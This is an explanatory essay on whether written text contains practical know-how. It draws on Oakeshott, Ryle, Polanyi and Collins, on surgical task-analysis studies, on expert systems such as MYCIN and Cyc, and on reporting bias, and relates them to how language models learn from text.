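# Does written text contain practical know-how, or only what people managed to state about it?

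## Practical knowledge, stated rules and what a text can hold

Know-how is the ability to do something well, whether or not the person can explain how. A cook knows when a sauce is about to split, an experienced nurse sees that a patient is getting worse before the readings change, and most adults can tell when a remark will offend. People write about these things in recipes, textbooks, letters and court judgments, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of the know-how those texts contain. The disagreement now matters for engineering too, because language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn largely from written text.

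There are two main positions. On the residue view, writing preserves only what people managed to state about a practice. On the trace view, writing also bears marks of the skill that produced it, and a learner can recover some of that skill from those marks. The best-known argument for the residue view comes from Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), an English political philosopher.

### Oakeshott and the cookery book

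Oakeshott set out the argument in his 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics". He used "rationalism" to mean the belief that practical questions have correct answers, which anyone can reach by applying rules or calculating consequences. He argued instead that every human activity, including science and art, involves two kinds of knowledge. People can formulate technical knowledge precisely, but practical knowledge "exists only in use, is not reflective, and cannot be formulated in rules", in a phrase McIntyre quotes in *The Critique of Scientism*.

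*Romanticism in Politics*, Falck's review of Oakeshott's collected essays, lists examples of technical knowledge. A learner driver can find technique in a manual or the Highway Code, a cook can find it in a recipe collection, and a scientist has rules for observation, research and verification. A student can learn such things by heart, even by correspondence course. On Oakeshott's account, practical knowledge passes from one person to another only through apprenticeship. The master cannot teach it, but the apprentice picks it up through long contact with someone who constantly practises it.

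Both sorts of knowledge are present in any actual cooking or driving, and neither can replace the other. *The Secret of Political Wisdom* (1963), a review published by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American libertarian organisation, paraphrases Oakeshott as saying that a cookery book distils somebody's knowledge of cooking and helps only a reader who already knows roughly what to look for in it. He did not object to cookery books as such. For example, "fold in the egg whites" and "simmer until done" are good instructions for a person who has folded and simmered before, but they give anyone else an outcome without explaining how to reach it.

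People cooked before anyone wrote a recipe, and the recipe came out of the cooking. Oakeshott thought that rules and principles generally come out of practice in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* highlights his description of them as "abridgments" of customs, habits, traditions and skills. He applied this idea above all to political doctrines. He read John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* as a short summary, written afterwards, of how the English were already used to managing their affairs, whereas readers in eighteenth-century America and France took it for a set of first principles from which to build a government. For Oakeshott, the rationalist's error is to treat the summary as complete and then apply it somewhere that lacks the habits it summarised.

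An abridgment is derived from a practice and is also shorter than it, and the shortness matters more for what a text can hold. In a later essay, "Rational Conduct", Oakeshott allowed that "part (but never the whole)" of knowing how to do a thing can afterwards be put into propositions. In an essay on teaching, he described judgement as the component that no set of propositions can specify, however long the set. The part that propositions leave out may not be wise, since experience and judgement also go wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, and a practice can pass on bad habits as reliably as good ones.

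### Ryle, Polanyi and Collins

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, drew nearly the same line at nearly the same time, and McIntyre thinks it likely that neither man took it from the other. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he knows. The opponent can recite them all but may still play stupidly, because he cannot see which maxim suits the position or what following it would mean there. Further rules about when to use the rules would raise the same difficulty. Knowing how therefore differs from knowing that something is the case, and it shows in what a person does. Ryle held that rules are at work in a practice before anyone can state them, and that the stated versions belong in manuals for novices. The recipes of Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, describe how good cooks cook, but citing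 them does not make someone a good cook.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, considered skill from the point of view of the person who has it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist may not know how he keeps his balance, or may be quite mistaken about it, and still ride without difficulty. Polanyi argued that the cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and that attending to the acts themselves would spoil the performance. Recognising a face works in a similar way. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features on slides, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness served only as one clue among others. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi summarised the general point as "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what a person knows and uses without stating it,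 and often without being able to state it.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins objected that the word "tacit" covers several different situations, and he distinguished three. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of relations between people, who may keep secrets, assume others already know, or never have noticed that something matters. People could write this knowledge down, and sometimes they do. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write out the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but people cannot use the equations fast enough to stay upright, so they learn by riding. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living there. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires knowing what drivers in that town expect, and those expectations vary by place and change over the years.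 Collins considered this third kind the hard one because nobody knows how to make it explicit.

The claim that practical knowledge cannot be formulated can mean several things. It may mean only that nobody has formulated it yet. It may mean that the skilled person cannot formulate it, though an observer might; Polanyi himself granted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill. Ryle thought it always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and denied only that having the explanation amounts to having the skill. Oakeshott made the strongest claim, that some practical knowledge cannot be put into any possible statement, and the residue view needs something close to it.

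### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its makers first assemble a corpus, the text it will train on, which for a large model runs to trillions of words from web pages, books, news, forum threads, computer code and other available text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next piece of the corpus (a word, or part of one) from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which start at random values. The training procedure compares each prediction with the piece that actually comes next and adjusts the numbers to make that piece slightly more probable.

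Pretraining tries to reduce a penalty, added up over the whole corpus. At each step, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and zero for a probability of 1.

The training formula treats a stated rule like any other text. The model is trained to predict a sentence explaining how the knight moves, just as it is trained to predict the nineteenth move of a tournament game or a paragraph in which a barrister concedes a weak point before pressing a strong one. If a regularity in how skilled people write or act would improve prediction, training pushes the model towards it, whether or not anyone has ever put it into words. Training pushes just as hard towards the regularities of unskilled people, who also write a great deal. How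 well the model learns either kind has to be tested by experiment.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its own answers, or on its attempts at tasks where the result can be checked, such as by running a program to see whether it works. A finished model's skill therefore does not by itself show what the corpus contained, because the skill may have come from many thousands of corrected attempts instead.

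### The residue view as an argument

Stated in steps, the residue view runs as follows:

1. Nobody can formulate practical knowledge.
2. Text consists of formulations.
3. So text lacks practical knowledge, and a learner that has only text will lack it too.

Even if the first premise is true, at least in Oakeshott's form, where part of the know-how gets into words and the rest never does, the conclusion still depends on the second premise, which uses "formulation" in a different sense. In the first premise, a formulation is a rule, maxim or description of method that states how to do something. The second premise needs the word to cover everything anyone writes, including the many texts that don't state how to do anything.

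Chess is a good example because its players produce so many kinds of text. Under the rule book, a player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook has moved, and the game is drawn if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. Someone who has mastered only the rules can play a legal game but will lose to almost anybody. A strategy manual adds advice, such as to castle early, put rooks on open files and keep knights away from the edge of the board. The stupid opponent in Ryle's story has in effect memorized such a manual. Its advice is still technical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense, because it abridges what good players do, and they depart from it whenever the position calls for something else.

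A newspaper report of a chess match describes a performance without giving advice. It may mention that White gave up a bishop for no visible return and that Black resigned a dozen moves later. The journalist picks out what seemed surprising, and so leaves out forty sound, ordinary moves in favor of one spectacular one. The journalist's sense of which moment decided the game may still reveal some know-how, though that is as much skill in reporting as in chess.

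The list of moves in a chess game, which players call the score, usually contains only entries such as "Nf3", for a knight moving to the square f3. It states no rules and gives no advice, but it shows which moves strong players chose. A typical middlegame position allows about thirty or more legal moves, and the score records about forty choices for each side. With enough scores, a reader who had never seen the rule book could notice that entries beginning with N always follow one pattern across the board. The reader could also notice which legal moves strong players make and in what circumstances, which is close to what the manual was meant to abridge. Researchers have trained language models on such lists.

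In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) described a human counterpart, a boy who learns chess without hearing or reading the rules. He watches other people's moves and notices which of his own they allow and which they reject. He learns to play correctly but cannot state the rules. The comparison with a list of moves is good but incomplete, because the boy gets corrections. A score records the moves players made and hardly ever the ones an opponent would have refused, so a learner with only scores has to infer what is forbidden from what never occurs. Pretraining resembles the boy's watching, and some kinds of post-training resemble the corrections he gets.

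In correspondence chess, the text is even closer to the practice. Players send their moves by post or e-mail, and sending a card that reads "Nf3" makes the move. People also carry out the activity itself in writing when they draft contracts, prove theorems, write programs, argue in letters to the editor or send condolences. The second premise fails most clearly for texts like these. A well-drafted contract, for example, is an instance of skilled drafting, even though it contains no instructions for drafting contracts.

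A text can therefore be a rule for a practice, a report about it, a record of it, or a part of the practice that is done in writing. The residue argument works only for rules and perhaps for much reporting. The trace view depends on records and on practice done in writing. It does not follow that these contain much know-how, and there are two reasons for caution.

A text may belong to one practice while being about another. A recipe abridges cooking, but it is also a complete piece of recipe writing, which is a skill of its own. Ryle noted that advising people about conduct requires the ability to abstract, to express and to impress, while behaving well does not. A corpus of a million recipes is a rich record of how people write recipes, but how much it holds about handling dough is a separate question. A learner could become fluent at writing recipes and still be helpless at handling dough.

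The other comes from Oakeshott's side. He required contact with someone who is practising, and an admirer of his might say that a record is what remains when the contact is over. The score of a game leaves out the moves the player considered and rejected, the twenty minutes spent on one of them, and the look on the opponent's face. This shows that records are also incomplete, but that is a weaker claim than the one the residue view started with, because an incomplete record can still hold something that no stated rule holds. How much it holds will vary from one activity to the next and can't be worked out from the nature of rules.

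### A working test for "contains"

People who ask whether a corpus contains know-how want to know whether a learner could get it from there. This suggests testing whether a learner trained on the corpus alone handles new cases better than a learner given only the rules the corpus states. If so, the corpus contains know-how beyond those rules. In a literal sense, no text can contain practical knowledge, because such knowledge exists only in use and a book does not do anything, but in that sense a book cannot contain technical knowledge either, because it does not know facts.

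A chess test would compare two learners who both have the rule book. One would also get move-by-move records of many games, and the other would get every maxim that anyone could extract from the manuals. A strong player or a chess program would then judge their moves in positions that appear in none of this material. If the learner with the game records does better, the records contained something that the maxims did not.

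The new cases provide most of the evidence of skill. Ryle asked how anyone could tell whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye is skilled or lucky. One shot is not enough to tell, but a skilled soldier can hit the target or come near it again when the wind gets up, the range changes and the target moves. Ryle's other example was a drunkard playing chess who happens to make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck because his other moves make no sense. A model needs the same scrutiny. Its training text, which runs to trillions of words, may also already include the supposedly new case, and a good answer would then show only that the model had memorized an answer.

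If the second learner is a language model, it can't be trained only on a list of rules, because it needs a great deal of ordinary text to learn the language they are written in. In practice an experimenter has to settle for something rougher, such as training two models on the same general text, then adding the records for one and the stated rules for the other. Post-training has to be left out or be identical for both, because otherwise the difference between them may come from corrected practice. Some know-how will also be hard to score, since there is no agreed way to mark a letter of condolence, for example, as there is to decide who won a game of chess.

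The test refers to a learner because what a text can teach depends on who is reading it. In Oakeshott's example, a cook learns a good deal from a cookery book that teaches a complete beginner very little. Polanyi made this dependence explicit when he discussed how skills are taught. The teacher's instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to cross by intelligent effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. In his earlier book *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi imagined an anatomy student who has a complete set of thin cross-sections of the human body. The sections fix the position of every organ, but the student may still not understand how the organs lie together in space, because that has to be worked out from the sections.

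A test of whether a text contains a skill is informative only when the learner starts without that skill. A grandmaster who reads a game score sees the plan behind it, but could have thought of such plans anyway, so the score may only have prompted one. A language model at the beginning of pretraining meets this condition better than any human could. It starts with no chess skill, no English and no physical or social experience, so whatever it can do after pretraining comes from the corpus and a general procedure for finding patterns.

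Having only text to learn from also makes a model's failures hard to interpret. A baker who reads "springy" in a recipe connects it with the feel of dough under a thumb, while a model in pretraining on text can connect it only with the other places where the word occurs. If the model then gives bad advice about dough, traces of the baker's skill may be missing from the corpus, or they may be there in a form that only someone who has felt dough can use. It may also be that a larger model, or one with ten times as many recipes, would have found them. Success on new cases therefore shows that the text held enough for that learner, but failure shows only that this learner did not extract the skill from this much text.

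## What is lost when experts explain their skill

In Ryle's story, a clever chess player tells his opponent everything he can think of, but the opponent still plays stupidly. Even complete advice may be useless to someone who cannot apply it. The clever player may also have left out much of what he does without noticing. Philosophers have argued about how rules are applied since the 1940s, and researchers in medical education have measured how much surgeons leave out by filming them as they teach.

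### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

Ryle attacked a view he called intellectualism, which holds that an action is intelligent because the person first considered a suitable rule, or some other proposition, and then acted on it. Suppose a chess player acts on the maxim that rooks belong on open files. To do that well, she has to see that the position calls for this maxim rather than the one about keeping the king safe. People choose maxims well or badly, so an intellectualist has to say that she chose well by considering a further rule about when open files matter more than the king. She has to choose and apply that rule too, which takes another rule. If every intelligent act required an earlier one, nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

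Ryle borrowed a second illustration from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another proposition: if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites it but still does not see. The teacher can go on adding propositions forever. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, rather than knowing an additional fact.

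Intellectualism was out of favour for decades, until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of it in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their reply to the regress argument, which depends on the assumptions that people use their knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, and that they must contemplate a proposition before using their knowledge of it. Stanley and Williamson accepted the first assumption only for things people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, unlike a clumsy person who trips. But people often contemplate a proposition without meaning to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without setting out to think about it. Contemplation of that kind needs no know-how, so the regress stops at the first step.

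Some philosophers still think a regress argument can work. Noë, in *Against intellectualism* (2005), did not defend Ryle's own version but thought a closely related one would succeed. One recent version does not require that applying a maxim be deliberate. A player may apply the right maxim without setting out to do so, and this can still be intelligent, so we must again explain what made it intelligent.

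Stanley and Williamson also gave a positive account. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, restates it as the claim that people know how to do something if they know, of some relevant way of doing it, that it is a way for them to do it. This condition seems too easy to meet. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson answered that the beginner knows the right proposition but not under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means that she does not grasp it in the way that someone who can act on it does. Critics have complained that this reintroduces know-how under another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that it does not solve the problem.

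The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tried to clarify what it means to represent a task practically by drawing a comparison with computer programs. A program breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out. On Pavese's account, a person who represents a task practically has likewise broken it down into parts she can already perform. A recipe breaks cooking down in this way only for a cook who can already fold and simmer.

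On both the intellectualist account and Ryle's, a reader of rules has to bring something that is not in the rules, so the dispute between them matters less than it might seem to the question of what writing holds. On the intellectualist account, know-how is knowledge of a proposition, but a speaker may be able to express that proposition only by pointing and saying "that way", and nobody can grasp it in the practical manner without already having some ability. Printing the proposition would therefore not give readers the ability. On Ryle's account, readers have to supply the skill of using the maxims a book gives them.

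### What the regress leaves open

The regress does show that rules alone are never enough. However many rules a manual contains, somebody has to apply them, and at some point that person has to act without consulting another rule. This does not make any particular piece of know-how impossible to state, since one rule may describe how to apply another.

Ryle used "knowledge-that" to mean considering recipes or other instructions in order to guide one's actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*. A language model does not normally work like that. When it continues a chess game, it does not look up a sentence about putting rooks on open files and then decide whether to follow it. Pretraining has already adjusted its weights, a little for that sentence and a little for each of the many games in which a strong player put a rook on an open file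 or had a reason not to. Ryle thought that people acquire skills through exercises "corrected by criticisms and inspired by examples and precepts". A large corpus contains precepts and many more examples.

Ryle distinguished drill, which teaches a circus seal its tricks, from training, which teaches a recruit to judge his own shooting. An admirer of Ryle could still reasonably object that predicting the next word a few trillion times looks a lot like drill. Whether it produces more than habit depends on how the model handles new cases, which we can't determine from Ryle's regress argument.

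### What surgeons left out

Real experts pass on far fewer of their maxims than the clever player in Ryle's story, who manages to pass on all of his. The best measurements of this come from surgery, where researchers have used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods in which experts describe how they carry out a task. The interviewer takes the expert through the job and asks about the equipment, each step, when the expert would do something else, and the signs that a step has worked.

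*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) concerns the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the airway of a patient who cannot otherwise breathe. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it. They then interviewed those experts and three other surgeons, and drew up a reference list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. On average, the filmed experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When they did mention an action, they usually said only what to do, and they explained how to do it for just 13% of the actions on the list.

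In an earlier study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, tried to rule out the possibility that teachers leave things out deliberately to spare a beginner. They asked three surgeons, whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, to think aloud as thoroughly as possible, and afterwards let them add anything they had missed. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the essential steps and explained how to do 50%. The other two mentioned 46% and 50%, and explained 30% and 26%. All three voiced fewer than half of the decisions.

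How much experts omit varies with the procedure. Surgeons who described how to place a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into one of the large veins, left out 34% of the decisions, compared with 73% for the cricothyrotomy. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* (Riggle, Wadman and colleagues, 2013) describes catheter insertion as linear and well documented, which may explain the difference. Surgeons who have read and followed a written protocol many times already have words for its steps. If so, experts are best at explaining skills that other people have already written down.

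These studies are very small. Each filmed group had three surgeons from one university, and the cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so each decision moves a surgeon's score by 20 percentage points. In the colonoscopy study, one person did all the analysis, so nobody checked the coding. The surgeons were also demonstrating while they talked, and a teacher has less need to describe hand movements that are in full view. Counting only what they said would be a flaw in a study of teaching, but it is the right measure for the question of what gets into words.

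The percentages could be too high or too low. A sensible teacher might skip some items on the colonoscopy list, such as obtaining the patient's consent. Other items give credit for very little. One decision point is determining how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A surgeon gets full marks for saying that this needs judging, but the list doesn't specify how hard is too hard for a particular patient and amount of resistance. The cricothyrotomy checklist includes confirming the location by touch but doesn't describe what the right place feels like. The lists can't show the loss of anything that no surgeon put into words, so the true loss may well be larger than 71% or 73%.

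For the same reason, these results give only limited support to Oakeshott. Everything the surgeons omitted could be put into words, because some surgeon did so in an interview. The studies measure how much experts leave out that they could have said. They don't test whether experts also have know-how that can't be put into words.

### Automatic skill and mistaken explanations

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. A beginner pays attention to each step of a task. With years of practice the steps run together, go faster and need less attention, and on this account the expert loses conscious access to them. This would explain why the surgeons were much better at naming actions than at describing how to do them, since practice automates how an action is done.

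Automation explains the omissions for cricothyrotomy less well. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a fairly simple operation that even expert surgeons seldom perform, yet the omissions were largest for this procedure. Surgeons may have automated the cutting and holding, which they have done thousands of times in other operations, but they are unlikely to have automated the decisions about when to perform a cricothyrotomy. They may have left out some details because they had forgotten them, since the procedure is rare, or because they assumed the trainees knew them. In all of these studies, researchers inferred automation from what was missing rather than measuring it directly.

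An expert's explanation can also be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which something changed people's behaviour or opinions and they could not say what had happened. In one, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions and led them to believe they had freely chosen to. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the one they had always held, while students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

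Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain why they did something, they usually report a cause that their general theories make plausible, without having observed the real one. Their explanation is therefore right when the real influence was conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it was neither. Applied to expertise, this suggests that a doctor who correctly senses that a patient is seriously ill may cite the sign listed in the textbook, when she actually reacted to the patient's colour or the way he answered a question. Her explanation then goes into the case notes and the next textbook, so the written record contains a plausible method that she did not use.

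It is uncertain how far the finding applies to experts. Most of the experiments concerned attitudes and motives that the experimenter had manipulated without the participants' knowledge, which is a hard test, and none of the participants was exercising a skill built up over years. The interpretation is also disputed. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings; a pair's position on the table affected the choice, but the shoppers did not mention it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) distinguishes the hidden cause of a decision from the process of deciding, and objects that people may be ignorant of the cause and still report the process correctly. The objection seems fair as a defence of introspection, but it helps little when someone is trying to learn a skill from an expert's account, because the learner needs to know what the expert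 was responding to. It is safer to compare the account with the performance, as the surgical researchers did with film and others have done with recorded tutoring.

### What questions and extra experts recover

At the start of their interviews, the cricothyrotomy surgeons described the operation from memory and covered 44% of the reference list. Once the interviewer began asking questions, they reached 66%, or about 31 of the 46 items. They recalled much of what they had left out when asked, for example, what they would do if the usual landmark was hard to find, or how they knew that a step had worked. Answering a question about a particular situation is closer to using the skill than reciting the steps is, because the expert has something to react to. An interviewer who is not a surgeon also doesn't know what surgeons take for granted, and so asks about it.

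Adding experts helps for a different reason, which is that one may mention what another forgets. Suppose each surgeon has a 44% chance of mentioning any given item, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* surgeons miss an item is then 0.56 to the power of *k*, so three surgeons would between them mention 82% of the list, and six would mention 97%. If they all forget the same items, however, six surgeons will mention no more than one does. Real experts fall somewhere between these two cases. Sullivan and colleagues cite work in other fields suggesting that an analysis needs between two and five experts. That would make sense if the experts' omissions differed a good deal, but it could also mean that later experts forget the same items as earlier ones and so add nothing.

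Teaching this recovered knowledge does seem to help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn the cricothyrotomy from the usual course or from one based on interviews with six experts. Both groups watched a demonstration and practised on a model with feedback. Judges who did not know which course each trainee had taken gave the interview-based group an average of 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge. The result probably overstates the new course's benefit somewhat, since the judges' checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching, and the instructor had been one of the experts interviewed. Across healthcare, Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45%. Clark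 helped develop the method and run several of the surgical studies.

A language model's corpus has many more than six authors, and some of them bring out what experts leave unsaid, as an interviewer would, without meaning to. A beginner on a baking forum asks why the dough tore, and four people answer with things that no recipe mentions. An examiner's report explains what the weaker candidates failed to consider. The surgical results therefore give a poor idea of how much of a skill is missing from a corpus. They measure one expert speaking on one occasion, and different surgeons omit different things, so those percentages can't be extrapolated to medical writing as a whole.

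Combining accounts from many writers has two limits. The six cricothyrotomy experts reviewed the merged list and corrected it, but nobody reconciles the texts in a corpus, so a model in pretraining gets mistaken advice along with sound advice. Adding writers also helps only where they leave out different things. If all surgeons omit something for the same reason, more accounts from surgeons won't supply it. This may be why physicists in the early 1970s could not get a new kind of laser to work from documents alone.

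### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers and companies tried to build skill out of experts' statements by writing expert systems, programs that reasoned from if–then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers down as rules and ran the program on some cases. The engineer then used the program's mistakes as prompts for a form of cognitive task analysis, going back to the specialist when the program got a case wrong. The specialist would often think of a condition he had never mentioned.

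MYCIN, a program that a team at Stanford University built to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, had several hundred rules. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists in infectious disease rated its treatment plans for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's own doctors. With enough patience, people can state enough of a narrow skill for a machine to do useful work with it, which is more than a strict reading of Oakeshott suggests.

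Getting knowledge out of experts was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who did much to found the field of expert systems, described it as the field's bottleneck, and the phrase "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" stuck. According to Sullivan and colleagues, a trained analyst needs about 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. More work followed, because a new rule could disrupt the behaviour of older ones, and a system had no other knowledge to use when it met a case that its expert had not thought to mention.

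One way around the bottleneck was to collect experts' decisions instead of asking them for rules. In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky tried both on 15 soybean diseases. A plant pathologist supplied rules for telling the diseases apart, and a program derived its own from 290 diagnosed plants. On 340 other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 98%. The program still relied on some stated knowledge, since specialists had chosen which features of each plant to record. But the diagnosed cases contained a good deal of information about telling the diseases apart that the pathologist had not managed to put into his rules.

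## What writers leave out because readers already know it

The surgeons who taught on film left out steps they had stopped noticing, but writers also leave out things they are aware of, because they expect readers to know them. A recipe writer doesn't tell the cook to peel the bananas for banana bread, and a novelist who sends a character upstairs doesn't add that she moved her legs. Collins would class this as relational tacit knowledge, since people could write it down but rarely have a reason to. A learner that has only text may miss such facts and mistake the unusual cases, which people do write about, for the normal ones.

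### Reporting bias and its cause

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of this habit in his essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that conversation is usually cooperative and that cooperative speakers follow four kinds of maxims. They give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (manner). Because listeners expect this, they can work out things that nobody said. For example, if a neighbour remarks that the bus was on time today, you can infer that it often isn't.

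If people follow the maxim of quantity, they will seldom state what their audience takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, checked this against counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". Phrases such as "my head" or "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "spleen" appeared 47,000 times, though nearly everybody has both. They call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias".

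Their crash figures show how large the gap can be. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes. That comes to about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough, because people on the web also write about crashes in other years and countries, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

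Informativeness only partly explains what people write down. Gordon and Van Durme add that people write about what they care about, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out unusual things that don't matter. A report on a forest fire will list the houses lost but not the chipmunks, and people don't usually record a scratch on a stranger's left arm. The bias also varies with the kind of writing, since sports pages and financial newspapers overrepresent different parts of life. Gordon and Van Durme warn that, at worst, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge a machine could learn from text.

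### Cyc

Almost thirty years earlier, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat had drawn a more drastic conclusion from the same habit. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. The name comes from "encyclopedia", and the original plan was to enter the contents of a one-volume desk encyclopedia. The team soon decided that it was more important to enter what an encyclopedia's writers assume their readers already know.

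*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of knowledge that writers leave out. You have to be awake to eat. Nobody can remember the future. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Such facts are unlikely to appear even in children's books, and Lenat thought stating them to another person would probably be "confusing or insulting". By 1995, the CYC project had taken about a hundred person-years, and its staff had written roughly a million such statements.

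Lenat considered having a program learn common sense by reading, but rejected the idea because the program would already need common sense to understand the text. For example, a reader of "The box is in the pen" has to know roughly how big boxes and writing pens are to realise that the pen is an enclosure. Lenat therefore wanted people to enter a large initial stock of knowledge by hand, after which the program could begin to learn from text. He also held that statistics about which words occur together would not resolve such ambiguities.

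Cyc was in effect an engineering plan based on the residue view, applied to common sense instead of expert skill. Lenat was right that people rarely assert common-sense facts, but they constantly write sentences that depend on them. In one of his examples, Mary fills a teakettle and, "when it whistled, she poured the water into her teacup". The sentence doesn't state that kettles heat water, but many sentences about kettles, whistling, steam and tea make sense together only if they do. Large language models now distinguish the two kinds of pen, although nobody entered statements about the size of boxes.

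Entering facts by hand did not avoid reporting bias either. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Lenat's story that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its staff had entered facts only about people from that period who were worth mentioning.

### Working back from what people mention

Bananas are the usual example in this research, because people mostly see yellow ones but write more often about green ones. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. Some invented numbers show how this can happen and what would be needed to correct it. Suppose writers see 10,000 bananas, 95% of them yellow and 5% green, and mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 60% of the green ones.

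| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas seen | 9,500 | 500 |
| Chance that a writer mentions the colour | 2% | 60% |
| Mentions of the colour | 190 | 300 |
| Mentions divided by that chance | 9,500 | 500 |

Green accounts for 300 of the 490 mentions of colour, or about 61%. A learner that assumes the mentions are representative will conclude that most bananas are green. If it also has an estimate of how likely writers are to mention each colour, it can divide the counts by those rates, as in the last row, and recover the original 95% yellow.

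The learner needs only the ratio between the two rates, which here is 30 to 1, and even a poor estimate of it is useful. If the estimate is that writers mention green 10 times as readily as yellow, the yellow share comes out at 86%, and if it is 100 times, at 98%. Yellow comes out as the more common colour with any ratio above about 1.6, so it is much easier to name the typical colour of a thing than to estimate how typical it is.

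However, the learner can't work out the ratio from the counts alone. If 39% of bananas were yellow and writers mentioned both colours equally often, the counts would still be 190 and 300. The learner needs other evidence about what writers find normal, and text contains several kinds.

Paik and colleagues found in Google Books that a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. If writers rarely put a colour word before an object's name, that suggests the object has a usual colour, but it doesn't show which colour.

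Writers also reveal their expectations when they report something that goes against them. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions that do this. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the "but" makes sense only if the writer thinks dropped glasses tend to break. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have them. "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. Gordon and Schubert used simple word patterns to estimate how often people do ordinary things such as eating a sandwich or getting married. "Still green" and "not yet yellow" would similarly reveal what a writer expects of bananas, as would a complaint that the shop had only green ones. A writer who begins a sentence with "most bananas" is generalizing about bananas more directly.

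Some of these clues are weak. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies that pencils aren't always blue, but a reader who knows nothing else about pencils can't tell whether blue ones are rare.

Under the maxim of quantity, what is too obvious to mention depends on the audience, so writing for some audiences is another source of obvious facts. People who write for toddlers, foreign learners or readers of a botanical guide do say that bananas are yellow. A large corpus contains a good deal of such writing, so it can include a fact that almost every text about the subject leaves out.

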